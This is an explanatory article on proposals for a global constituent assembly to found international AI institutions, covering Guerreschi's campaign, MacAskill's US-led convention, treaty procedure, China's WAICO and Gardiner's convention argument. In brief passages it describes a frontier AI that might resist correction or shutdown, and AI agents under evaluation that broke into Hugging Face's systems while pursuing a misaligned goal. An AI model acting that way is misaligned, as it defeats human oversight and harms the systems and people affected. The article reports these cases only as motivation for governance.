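# A Global Constituent Assembly to Found International Institutions for Advanced AI

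## What a global constituent assembly for AI is

A global constituent assembly for AI is a proposed meeting at which delegates from many states would write the founding treaty, or charter, of a new international organisation for advanced artificial intelligence. Their governments would agree beforehand what the organisation may do, roughly what it may cost and how the delegates will vote. Delegations from several dozen states would then meet for a fixed number of weeks in a neutral city such as Geneva. They would debate a draft charter clause by clause, vote on changes and finally vote on the whole text. After that, the assembly would dissolve, and each state would decide whether to ratify the charter. If enough states did, the organisation would come into being.

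A constituent assembly is a body that writes a country's constitution, as India's did between 1946 and 1949. No government has yet convened one for AI. The fullest plan comes from the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign launched in 2023 by Rufo Guerreschi and the Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva non-profit. The plan is modelled on the 1787 Philadelphia convention that wrote the United States constitution. In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, published a different plan for a convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would speed up its own development, and technology in general, far beyond past rates.

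### What the new bodies would be for

Much of the demand for international bodies comes from the fear that people will lose control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A system more capable than its makers might pursue aims that nobody meant to give it and resist correction or shutdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts human extinction among the possible results and proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using AI applications that are safe today.

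Misuse is a separate worry, since even a perfectly obedient system can serve the wrong person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction. It also warns of autocracies that rely on AI. A ruler with an automated army and police force no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers and officers who might refuse an order.

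Power could also become concentrated in a few states. The United States hosts roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose first report Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The figures don't measure what anyone could do with those machines, but they partly explain why the other 191 members of the UN might want a say.

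No international body would be needed if each country could deal with this alone. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) explains that this is hard because Washington and Beijing each fear that holding back would give the other the lead. It compares the situation to a stag hunt in game theory. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat for days, but a hunter who doubts the others will chase a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and the stag escapes. On this view, each side would prefer a shared slowdown and lacks only assurance that its rival will keep to it. Landemore and Tang think that independent checks on the labs and a witness all sides trust could provide that assurance without a coercive world regulator. It is therefore possible to accept their whole account of the problem and still doubt that a powerful new organisation is the solution.

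As for what such an organisation would do, *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts forty-nine proposals into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint research
- distributing benefits or access

The Initiative combines several of these in one organisation with three agencies. An AI Safety Agency would set global standards and enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI. The Initiative compares this agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A laboratory would build safe frontier systems and give members a reason to accept the ban. It would be a joint venture of states and firms, costing $15 billion or more. An IT Security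 Agency would certify the computing systems that inspections and confidential diplomacy depend on.

Governments may rank other goals above safety. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building highest, while most other groups put safety first. A state could therefore come to an assembly mainly to gain the laboratory, and accept the inspectors as a condition of getting it.

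### How states make a treaty, and what an assembly would change

A multilateral treaty usually begins with a mandate to negotiate on a given subject, which governments often give through a UN General Assembly resolution. Negotiations end with adoption, which settles the treaty's wording but binds no state. Representatives then sign the treaty. If it also requires ratification, signing only obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state agrees to be bound by the treaty when it ratifies, usually after its legislature has approved. The treaty enters into force only when it meets the conditions set in its text, most often a minimum number of ratifications.

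The later stages are visible in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). President Xi Jinping announced in July that the organisation had come into being, when China, the host country, had signed the agreement but not yet ratified it. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November, by which time the foreign ministry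 counted 38 founding members.

A constituent assembly would pass through the same stages. What its proposers want to change is how states get through them.

One change is that states would fix the rules before the assembly meets. In the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI*, participating states agree in advance on the scope, functions and approximate budget of the new organisation. The drawback is that much of the bargaining would move to preparatory talks, since agreeing on scope and budget is probably the hardest part of the negotiation. MacAskill observes that most of the work on a new country's constitution often happens well before the constitutional convention.

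Another change is that delegates who failed to reach wide agreement would decide by a supermajority, a required share of votes well above half. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 already allows an international conference to adopt a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. In practice, though, diplomats prefer consensus, which lets a single determined delegation hold up everyone else. Voting would stop one delegation from blocking the adoption of a charter, but a state that lost the vote could still stay out by declining to ratify.

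The Initiative's open call also puts a time limit on ratification, which is meant to keep governments from setting a finished text aside for ten years. MacAskill instead limits drafting, giving his convention one month so that delegates are forced to finish.

Finally, an assembly would found a formal intergovernmental organisation with its own organs and powers. *International AI Institutions* gives the World Health Organization as an example of this kind of body. Many treaties, by contrast, only impose duties on their parties, and some add a small secretariat.

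Ordinary conferences have had one or another of these features, but the proposals are distinctive in combining all of them. A constituent assembly for AI is a temporary body that meets under rules states have agreed beforehand and decides the text of a charter for a permanent intergovernmental organisation by vote. States then ratify or refuse the charter.

### Four things it is not

People are most likely to confuse the assembly with an AI summit. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, all 28 attending countries signed a declaration that acknowledged risks from AI, including problems of control. The campaign group PauseAI, which had lobbied for such a summit, notes that it produced no binding treaty. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that 60 of the 100 countries at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons,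 and that China did not. Neither the declaration nor the pledge was binding on the states that accepted it. All 193 UN member states took part in the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, but it too is a place for statements and discussion, and its delegates had no charter before them. The General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

A global citizens' assembly is different from a global constituent assembly, despite the similar name. Organisers select ordinary people as members, usually with the help of a lottery, so that together they resemble the world's population. The members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent assembly of this kind, launched in New York in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu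 and others. Patel and Wilson expected it to start deliberating on AI in early 2026.

The global citizens' assembly that did meet in those months discussed food and climate. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*, its 105 members held fourteen three-hour sessions online between 17 January and 14 March, in moderated groups arranged by time zone. This is good evidence that organisers can run a global assembly at modest scale, but it gives little indication of whether governments would listen to one on AI.

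Landemore and Tang would give citizens a bigger role by having an assembly, independent of both labs and governments, help set the pace of frontier AI. But pacing existing labs is a different task from founding an organisation by treaty.

A constituent assembly is harder to distinguish from a conference that negotiates a text great powers have already drafted. In both, delegates of many states meet, vote and send a charter home. MacAskill's example of such a conference is the United Nations, whose charter, in his account, the United States wrote almost entirely. The difference is whether delegates can change the draft. Every conference needs a draft to start from, and the Initiative itself foresees delegates working from a single common text. The meeting is a constituent assembly if a majority that does not include the drafters can rewrite an important clause. It is closer to a signing ceremony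 if the drafters can refuse every change they dislike and the other delegates can only accept or reject the text. This is a matter of degree, and a conference could begin as one and gradually become more like the other.

A constituent assembly writes one text and then disbands, whereas a world parliament would sit permanently and pass laws. The two are easy to confuse here because the Initiative wants citizens to elect some of the delegates directly and describes the result as a global democratic organisation. That organisation might well include something like a parliament, and the Initiative plans periodic reviews of the charter. But the assembly would make no rules for AI companies or anyone else, and the Initiative would bind it to subsidiarity, the principle that higher levels of government act only where lower ones cannot do the job.

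### Two borderline cases

MacAskill's convention would start when a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, judged that the intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would have promised in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month at that point, and would hold the convention during the pause. Any country that verifiably paused too, and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing rivals' trained models, could send delegates "to provide input". The convention would draft a series of treaties on subjects including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings.

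This plan has the deadline, although MacAskill would allow an extension, and it settles some of the rules beforehand, but it lacks the vote. He expects that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots", which would leave the other delegates as advisers. The treaties also do not have to create an organisation, though he mentions an international collaboration on further AI development as one way of keeping the agreements enforceable. The convention therefore does not meet the definition. It would if the United States accepted a voting rule under which it could lose, and if at least one of the treaties founded a permanent body. MacAskill has considered giving other countries more power and does not rule it out, but he argues for the weaker version because he thinks it is much more feasible politically. He may be right about that. The definition does not rank meetings by their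 value, and a US-led convention would achieve more than a constituent assembly if the assembly never met.

Suppose a citizens' assembly writes a complete charter, and fifty governments have promised to consider it. The assembly is still advisory, because the governments can rewrite the charter or drop it, and the citizens' version is only a draft until they adopt a text of their own. Their promise does have some political weight, since a government that ignores a report it asked for will have to explain itself. Campaigners already want something close to this. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), Davies asks the leaders of AI governance bodies to create "docking points" where they would "hear, consider and engage with" the results of public deliberation.

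The citizens' assembly would be a constituent assembly, even without diplomats, if the fifty governments made a stronger promise to submit its text unaltered for ratification at home, because the citizens' vote would then adopt the text. Davies does not ask for that promise. The Initiative would give citizens a part in adoption by reserving a small share of seats for people chosen at random, who would vote alongside the delegates of states.

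## Who has proposed one and what came of it

Rufo Guerreschi, then a young campaigner for global democracy, proposed a world constituent assembly in 2007, sixteen years before he applied the idea to AI. He took his plan to the Geneva congress of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for a democratic world federation. *A UN-blessed but democratic world constituent assembly?* (Guerreschi, 2007) proposed a way to found a new world organisation that the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not veto. A group of states, perhaps thirty with a fifth of the world's population, would form a caucus in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The caucus would pay for long public deliberations on the rules for electing a constituent assembly. Once it included half of the UN's members and represented half of the world's population, it would pass a resolution creating the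 constituent assembly under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly set up subsidiary bodies. States whose citizens approved the rules in a referendum would take part.

This early plan was stricter than the later one for AI. Joining would commit a state to the resulting treaty before anyone had written it, and the other members would impose economic penalties on any state that left within ten years. The AI plan lets each state see the charter before deciding whether to ratify it.

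Guerreschi reports that the congress approved his proposal. The caucus apparently never formed, since in spring 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative still listed a caucus as something it would eventually create. But the AI campaign reuses parts of the 2007 text, including the name "Open Transnational Constituent Assembly" and the threshold of half the world's population.

In between, Guerreschi founded the Trustless Computing Association and spent several years promoting a different international body, which would certify highly secure IT systems. The association discussed the idea with more than fifteen states. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative later adopted the proposed body as its IT Security Agency, which helps explain why one of the three agencies in a plan about frontier AI is for secure computing and diplomatic communications.

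### What Sam Altman meant by a "platonic ideal"

The campaign for an AI assembly began in March 2023 and has relied heavily on a remark made that month by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Six days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, he was discussing with the podcaster Lex Fridman how the model should respond to requests for hateful or dangerous material, and who should decide.

In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Altman described a "dream scenario" in which everyone on earth would have a thoughtful conversation about "where we want to draw the boundary on this system". It would be "something like the US Constitutional Convention", with people debating the issues and agreeing on overall rules, which OpenAI and other developers would then build into their systems. Within those limits, countries could set their own rules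 on matters such as free speech. Altman immediately added that this was "impractical as stated" and that OpenAI was looking for something close to it.

Altman was talking about rules for what AI systems may do, and he didn't mention a treaty, delegates from states or a new intergovernmental organisation. When Fridman asked whether OpenAI could hand the task over to humanity, Altman said no. He doubted that giving the job to the UN and accepting whatever came back would work, because OpenAI was responsible for the system and knew more than others about what was coming.

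The transcript doesn't support Guerreschi's accounts of the remark. In October 2023 he wrote that Altman had called for a global constituent assembly for the governance of AI. A month later, in an open letter to OpenAI, he wrote that the purpose of Altman's assembly was to establish "suitable intergovernmental organizations for AI". By late 2024 the Initiative's fact sheet said Altman had recommended the process behind the 1787 convention as an ideal way to make treaties.

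There is better evidence that Altman shared some of the campaign's aims. In the letter, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative quotes him as saying in June 2023 that people shouldn't trust OpenAI if, years later, it had not worked out how to start democratising control, and credits him with suggesting a global regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Supporting both ideas does not imply supporting a constituent assembly to carry them out, and Altman did not propose one.

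### The attempt to recruit states, 2023–2024

The campaign set its first deadlines in October 2023, in the Trustless Computing Association's *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications*. By the end of 2024, a diverse group of states was to agree on rules for electing the assembly, which would meet in Geneva for two months in 2025. Guerreschi argued that the United States and China were locked in a race, that unanimity rules and vetoes paralysed bodies such as the UN and the G20, and that most other states were too weak to act alone. He concluded that a few NGOs and willing states would have to bring the rest together, as he believed they had done for the International Criminal Court in the 1990s. He thought the attempt was worth making even with a 1% chance of success.

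He approached AI companies as well as governments. In a November 2023 letter, he asked OpenAI to move all its research and development into a consortium under global democratic control. In return, OpenAI would receive a share of the revenue as a contractor to the new laboratory, along with permanent privileged access to the laboratory's technology. Guerreschi predicted that this would raise the company's market value. From December the campaign also held what it called highly preliminary talks with three of the five leading US labs, but none of them joined.

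In March 2024 the campaign met the UN missions in Geneva of four African and South American states, which it did not name, and three of the missions sent their ambassadors. Early in April it received a letter of interest from the ambassador of a large regional organisation. The Trustless Computing Association's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* gives that organisation's membership as more than thirty states, but the ambassador's letter did not commit any of them.

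On 3 April 2024 Guerreschi conceded in the Trustless Computing Association's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger* that the plan had failed for the time being. He wrote that seven states and three labs had shown varying degrees of interest, but that he could not persuade them to attend the planned summit or join the Initiative, "except for one small state". For that reason he postponed the June summit without setting a new date.

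He did not name the small state, and he did not make clear whether it had joined the Initiative or only agreed to come to the summit. Most likely, no state ever formally joined. The Initiative's fact sheet from later that year mentions meetings with "interested states" and "formal interest" from the regional organisation, but no member state, and a campaign trying to attract governments would have had every reason to advertise its first one.

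Three weeks after conceding defeat, the association published the Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024). It lists forty individual signatories, among them:

- Richard Falk, emeritus professor at Princeton
- Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister
- Kay Firth-Butterfield, former head of AI at the World Economic Forum
- Wendell Wallach of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs
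- Marco Landi, a former president of Apple

Guerreschi and a colleague from the association are also on the list. None of the forty people listed is described as holding government office, and the space for organisations is empty, though the Initiative later counted seven NGOs and more than 45 individuals as supporters of the call. Signing created no legal obligation, but signatories agreed with the text and promised to promote the campaign as far as they could.

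According to the call, the lack of progress is due to how treaties are made, and governments already have the will to act. But the campaign had offered governments a new process that spring and they had declined to come and discuss it, which suggests they lacked that will. Their refusal is weak evidence about the idea itself, because a foreign ministry could easily turn down an invitation from so small an organisation without having any view on constituent assemblies. Guerreschi was then the campaign's only full-time member of staff, and he was unpaid. The same answer to invitations from a respected middle-sized country would be much stronger evidence.

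A smaller event did go ahead on 12 June 2024, alongside the G7 summit in Italy. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit was held along the G7 Summit in Italy*, two partly online panels discussed whether a constituent assembly would be a better way to make a treaty on AI. The association called the event preparation for the main summit, which it now planned for November.

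The date of that summit kept changing. The first conference in the series had been announced for 20 and 21 March 2024, then for June, a date Guerreschi gave up in April. Different parts of the fact sheet from late 2024 give three different dates: 20–21 November, 28–29 November in Geneva, and 5–6 December online. Around the turn of the year, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi's funding request on the donation site Manifund, listed the first summit as still to come, in spring 2025.

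The fact sheet also contains new, lower targets for recruiting states. The campaign would set a date for the assembly only after more than fifty states had joined, together accounting for at least half of the world's population and GDP.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First summit with states | March 2024, later moved to June, November and December 2024, then spring 2025 | One preparatory meeting of experts, June 2024 |
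| Agreed rules for electing the assembly | End of 2024 | No agreement |
| 3 to 7 states on board | December 2024 | No named member state |
| Two-month assembly in Geneva | 2025 | No assembly |
| 15 to 30 states on board | November 2025 | No named member state |

Money was short throughout. EU agencies had helped fund the association's earlier work on secure computing, but volunteers ran the AI campaign. In the fact sheet, the association asked for $80,000 to get through 2024 and $1.5 million over three years. The Manifund request raised nothing. By then volunteers had given more than 1,500 hours, about half of them Guerreschi's own. The plans grew nonetheless, and the estimated cost of the proposed laboratory rose from $10–20 billion in the letter to OpenAI to several hundred billion.

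### The turn to Washington, 2025–2026

In September 2024 Guerreschi announced the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which replaced the Trustless Computing Association as the campaign's main organization. Its name refers to a 1946 US proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The coalition formally launched on 18 December with partners that included PauseAI and the World Federalist Movement, to which Guerreschi had brought his first plan in 2007. It soon grew from six NGOs to ten. It was meant to include states too, but it recruited only NGOs and individuals.

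At first the coalition still called for a constituent assembly. In a January post, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) gave two reasons for not leaving the treaty to the United States and China. Outsiders would be unable to judge the progress of the talks until the two governments published a finished text, and other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in writing. He was willing to give powerful states more weight in the assembly, and he was already appealing to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping by name.

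Within a year Guerreschi had changed course. In an update on its Manifund page, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI describes "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". In early 2026 Guerreschi wrote that a perfect treaty signed by a hundred countries wouldn't matter unless the United States and China signed it too. He argued that because Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, the outcome depended on whether Trump could be persuaded to lead a treaty with Xi. This argument addresses who has the power to make an agreement, but not his earlier objection that states left out of the drafting would not comply.

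The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI relied mainly on a 356-page memo profiling more than fourteen people who might influence Trump's AI policy, including Vice President JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk and Pope Leo XIV. It also profiled Altman, whom Guerreschi had invited two years earlier to help found a global assembly. The memo described each person's interests and beliefs and suggested ways to win them over. In October 2025 Guerreschi toured Silicon Valley and Washington and reported more than 85 contacts, 23 of them with staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The coalition also drafted a programme, *The ASI Race*, for an invitation-only symposium in Rome in June 2026. It includes sessions on whether the Vatican could help bring about a treaty led by Washington.

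For early 2026, the coalition planned to get three or four of these people to agree to approach Trump together, around his expected meeting with Xi in April. By the autumn it claimed "working channels" to four of the twelve power brokers it was now targeting, but it reported no commitment from any of them. It held its first Washington roundtable in September, then turned the series into private consultations on what a US-China-led treaty might look like.

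It remained tiny, with one full-time director, a part-time chief operating officer and no office, and it spent about $7,500 a month. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund associated with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given it $60,000 in February 2025, and another $10,000 came through Manifund that October. In mid-2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised another $45,000, which Guerreschi said was less than he needed to host the September event decently. By late 2026 he was seeking $30,000 to cover the next ninety days and asking larger funders for about $800,000. His appeal describes the aim as a treaty led by the United States and China, and no longer mentions a constituent assembly.

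### How few authors the idea has

On 26 January 2026, MacAskill published his note on a convention called by the US. It is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which is mainly about a joint international project to build advanced AI. In the note, which is on the Forethought site and the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes it as part of "a research avenue that I don't currently plan to pursue further".

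Guerreschi is the only person who has worked out a plan for a global constituent assembly for AI and campaigned for it, and he has since put his effort into something else. MacAskill wrote one note about a related plan and did not pursue it further.

Guerreschi does cite better-known people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Tallinn, who have suggested the Baruch Plan as a model for AI, though he makes clear that they are not members of his coalition. But the Baruch Plan proposed what an international authority should control, and someone can support that kind of control while still expecting a few governments to negotiate it in private. The proposal for an assembly has also received little public criticism that might have improved it. Guerreschi's January 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk at length, drew no comments.

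## Whether to hold an assembly or take another route

Guerreschi could not recruit states, but his reasons for wanting an assembly may still be good ones. His writings add up to an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Preventing the worst harms from AI requires nearly every state to comply with common rules.
2. Forums that decide by consensus, or give some members a veto, produce weak texts.
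3. States will not accept intrusive bans that they had no part in drafting.
4. Founding assemblies have united rival states before.
5. States should therefore hold a founding assembly for AI.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because another way of making a treaty might get as many states to agree to an equally strong text with less trouble.

### How many states have to comply

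In June 2024 the Trustless Computing Association argued that reliably preventing the spread of dangerous AI would take "unprecedented global compliance". This argument gained some support in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

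But a danger to every country may come from only a few countries. The breach began at one American company. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China. If only the largest systems are dangerous, rules for two governments and a few firms would cover most of the problem today.

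The premise will probably become truer with time. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability, and anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. A company that dislikes strict rules could also move to a country without them. A lasting ban would therefore eventually need wide membership. That is a reason to build an organisation that can admit more members later, but it doesn't follow that most states must be present when it is founded.

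### Consensus, vetoes and weak texts

The association's open call blames the weakness of AI diplomacy on "unstructured summits and unanimous declarations". Joris de Mooij's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) offers some outside support for this. It argues that the inclusiveness that makes the UN's Global Dialogue legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder, and that countries will struggle to move beyond the lowest common denominator. However, the Dialogue has met only once, and nobody had asked it for a treaty.

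Arms control is a better test, because states have used both methods there. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, produced the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992. That treaty bans a whole class of weapons, lets inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice and has 193 parties. A UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by vote in 2017, with 122 states in favour. The nuclear treaty's terms are just as strict, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the talks or has joined since.

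Consensus did slow the chemical weapons negotiations, which lasted more than a decade. For AI, such a delay could matter more than a weaker text. Still, the premise that consensus weakens texts may partly reverse cause and effect, because governments that want a weak text have good reason to prefer a consensus rule. Under a different rule, they would still want a weak text and could stay out of a strong one.

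### Whether states obey rules they did not write

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is evidence against the claim that states excluded from drafting a treaty will refuse intrusive bans. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote its core and presented identical drafts to other governments in 1967. Around 190 states eventually joined, and nearly all of them renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections while five powers kept their arsenals.

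The states without nuclear weapons did win some changes, including promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of talks on disarmament. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and later built the bomb. So a weaker premise is more plausible, namely that states will accept a ban written mainly by others if they get something valuable in return and can bargain over the terms, though a few will refuse anyway.

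For AI, the valuable thing might be access to a shared laboratory, as in Guerreschi's plan. Washington and Beijing could offer access to computing power or frontier models on similar terms without calling an assembly. If resentment at being left out does lead states to disobey, the problem is worst with the most powerful ones. The United States and China are best able to ignore a charter, and they are also the states that an assembly of fifty would most likely outvote.

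The campaign's favourite example of an assembly uniting rivals is the Philadelphia Convention, but its delegates came from states that had just fought a war on the same side and already shared a congress.

### Procedure or political will

Governments have already created a new AI organisation without a constituent assembly. Twelve months after Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, 29 countries signed an agreement that, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, establishes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the signatories, along with Brazil, Russia, Serbia and others. In its open call of April 2024, the Trustless Computing Association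 wrote that what the world lacked was "not political will but rather a better treaty-making process". If that were right, these governments should have had trouble creating the organisation.

They also agreed to very little. The ministry's summary describes promoting cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and mentions no inspections or bans. Ordinary diplomacy is evidently quick enough when a powerful host wants an organisation that requires almost nothing of its members, but a different procedure might still help when members would have to give up a great deal.

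Recent American policy suggests that the United States, which will not license frontier models at home, is unlikely to let an international agency do so just because foreign delegates voted for it. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of June 2026 under which AI developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. At the Global Dialogue a month later, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States emphasised adoption and economic growth.

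Washington is willing to bring states together for other purposes. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the summer. So both powers are building their own international groupings. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and signed China's agreement within about three weeks, which suggests that at least some smaller states would rather not choose between them.

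A more defensible version of Guerreschi's claim is that a process in which governments commit together could reveal a will to act that nobody had seen before. Willingness is often conditional. A government may be ready to accept inspections only if its rivals do, which is roughly where Landemore and Tang think Washington and Beijing stand. Such governments would all refuse if approached one at a time.

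Ordinary treaties can do this too, by delaying entry into force until the important states have ratified. The proposed assembly adds voting, so that a minority that objects can't block the charter. The lack of such a procedure is therefore the obstacle only when most states want a strong charter, a few are blocking it, and the charter would still be worth having without those few. There is no sign yet that AI diplomacy has reached that point.

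### Gardiner's convention for future generations

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has made a parallel argument that is more developed than anything written in favour of an assembly for AI. He first proposed a global constitutional convention in *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014), using climate change as his main example, and restated the case in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations* (2022).

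Gardiner starts from a simple model of successive generations that do not overlap. Each generation cares only about what happens in its own time, and it can affect later generations but not earlier ones. Each can also take actions that benefit it modestly but severely harm its successors. Given those motives, every generation will take them, and the harms accumulate, so the fourth generation suffers from the choices of all three before it.

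Gardiner calls this the "tyranny of the contemporary". He considers it a permanent threat, like the tyranny of the majority in a democracy, and thinks political institutions ought to guard against it but currently don't. Most analysts treat climate change as a dilemma between states that all want to avoid the damage but are each tempted to leave prevention to others. Gardiner objects that this assumes governments look after their citizens' interests far into the future.

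His remedy is a deliberative body, like the one that met in Philadelphia, which would recommend new institutions and start the process of setting them up. He offers guidelines for it:

- It should consider a very broad range of global problems between generations, at a foundational level.
- It should aim mainly at permanent institutions with standing authority.
- People who will live in different periods should each have their own representatives, looking ahead for centuries and probably millennia.
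- The convention and other major institutions should be accountable to each other.
- Its design should make it highly likely that its recommendations are adequate to the task.

Most reformers prefer something smaller, such as an ombudsman for the future or a world climate bank. Gardiner answers with the "replication challenge". If reformers added chambers for future generations to national legislatures, nearly every country would need one to deal with global threats, and the chambers would have to coordinate by sending delegates to a global forum. The reformers would then have recreated his convention, but less directly. They would also need a legitimate body to authorise their reforms, which is another task he gives the convention.

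#### Objections to the convention

Anja Karnein, who shares Gardiner's concern for future generations, thinks he goes too far. She argues that open-ended mandates tend to lose focus and let people alive today pass off their own views as the interests of the unborn. Gardiner replies that every institution risks bias and overreach, and that checks, balances and transparency can reduce those risks. He suspects that people who raise these worries only about institutions for the future are acting out of self-interest. He may be right about some critics, but that doesn't answer Karnein's point that nobody can ask the unborn what they want.

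Karnein also thinks that it is fairly clear which policies could do permanent and devastating damage, and that bodies with specific goals would therefore be enough. Gardiner replies that scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck, and that although climate change was getting political attention by the mid-1960s, thorough investigation took much longer.

Karnein and Gardiner disagree most deeply about what people owe their successors. For Karnein, a policy becomes unacceptable when it permanently forces future generations to spend most of their creative energies on averting disasters they inherited. Gardiner asks readers to imagine a "squandering generation" that inherits a thriving society and knowingly runs it down for its own consumption and leisure, stopping just short of Karnein's threshold. He thinks most people would find this outrageous, and he is probably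 right. But the example only shows that her threshold is too lenient. Someone could accept a stricter one and still prefer institutions with narrow tasks.

In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (2017), Gardiner answers more practical objections. He denies that he is proposing a world government, since the convention would decide how to divide authority and could keep existing institutions as a check on new ones. He answers the charge that the plan is undemocratic by arguing that present institutions already fail to represent people's concern for later generations. He answers the charge that it is hopelessly slow by pointing out that the Philadelphia convention took a few months, while UN climate talks had by then taken more than twenty years. He says a global convention could be similarly fast "with real political will", a condition that puts him closer to Guerreschi's critics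 than to the open call.

Gardiner (2019), in *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generations*, argues that people who put their faith in other solutions, including "the emergence of a great leader", must answer the charge of naivety just as supporters of a convention must. Guerreschi's later hope that Trump would take the lead on a treaty with Xi seems open to the same charge.

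Marion Hourdequin supports the convention but worries about how Gardiner argues for it. In *Comments on Stephen Gardiner's "We Never Had Paris"* (2026), she warns that such a bleak diagnosis may be self-fulfilling. Some of her students accept it and conclude that only self-interest will motivate states. She also attributes part of the inaction to moral ambivalence. People who sincerely care about the future also value the comforts and institutions they have, and they resolve the conflict by telling themselves that there is no alternative. A new forum would not remove that ambivalence, including in governments that want both rapid growth from AI and protection against it.

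#### How far the argument applies to AI

Much of the replication challenge also applies to AI. If one country passed a strict law on frontier AI, developers could move elsewhere until other countries followed, and regulators would then have to agree on what to ban and how to check compliance. Gardiner's reply about foresight is, if anything, stronger for AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late. This risk favours a permanent institution that looks for new dangers over a treaty that lists the known ones.

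But even if piecemeal reform eventually leads to a global body, states may reasonably want to get there in stages and learn from each. An assembly for AI is also a piecemeal reform by Gardiner's standards, because it would create an organisation for a single technology, and he criticises the world climate bank for being that narrow.

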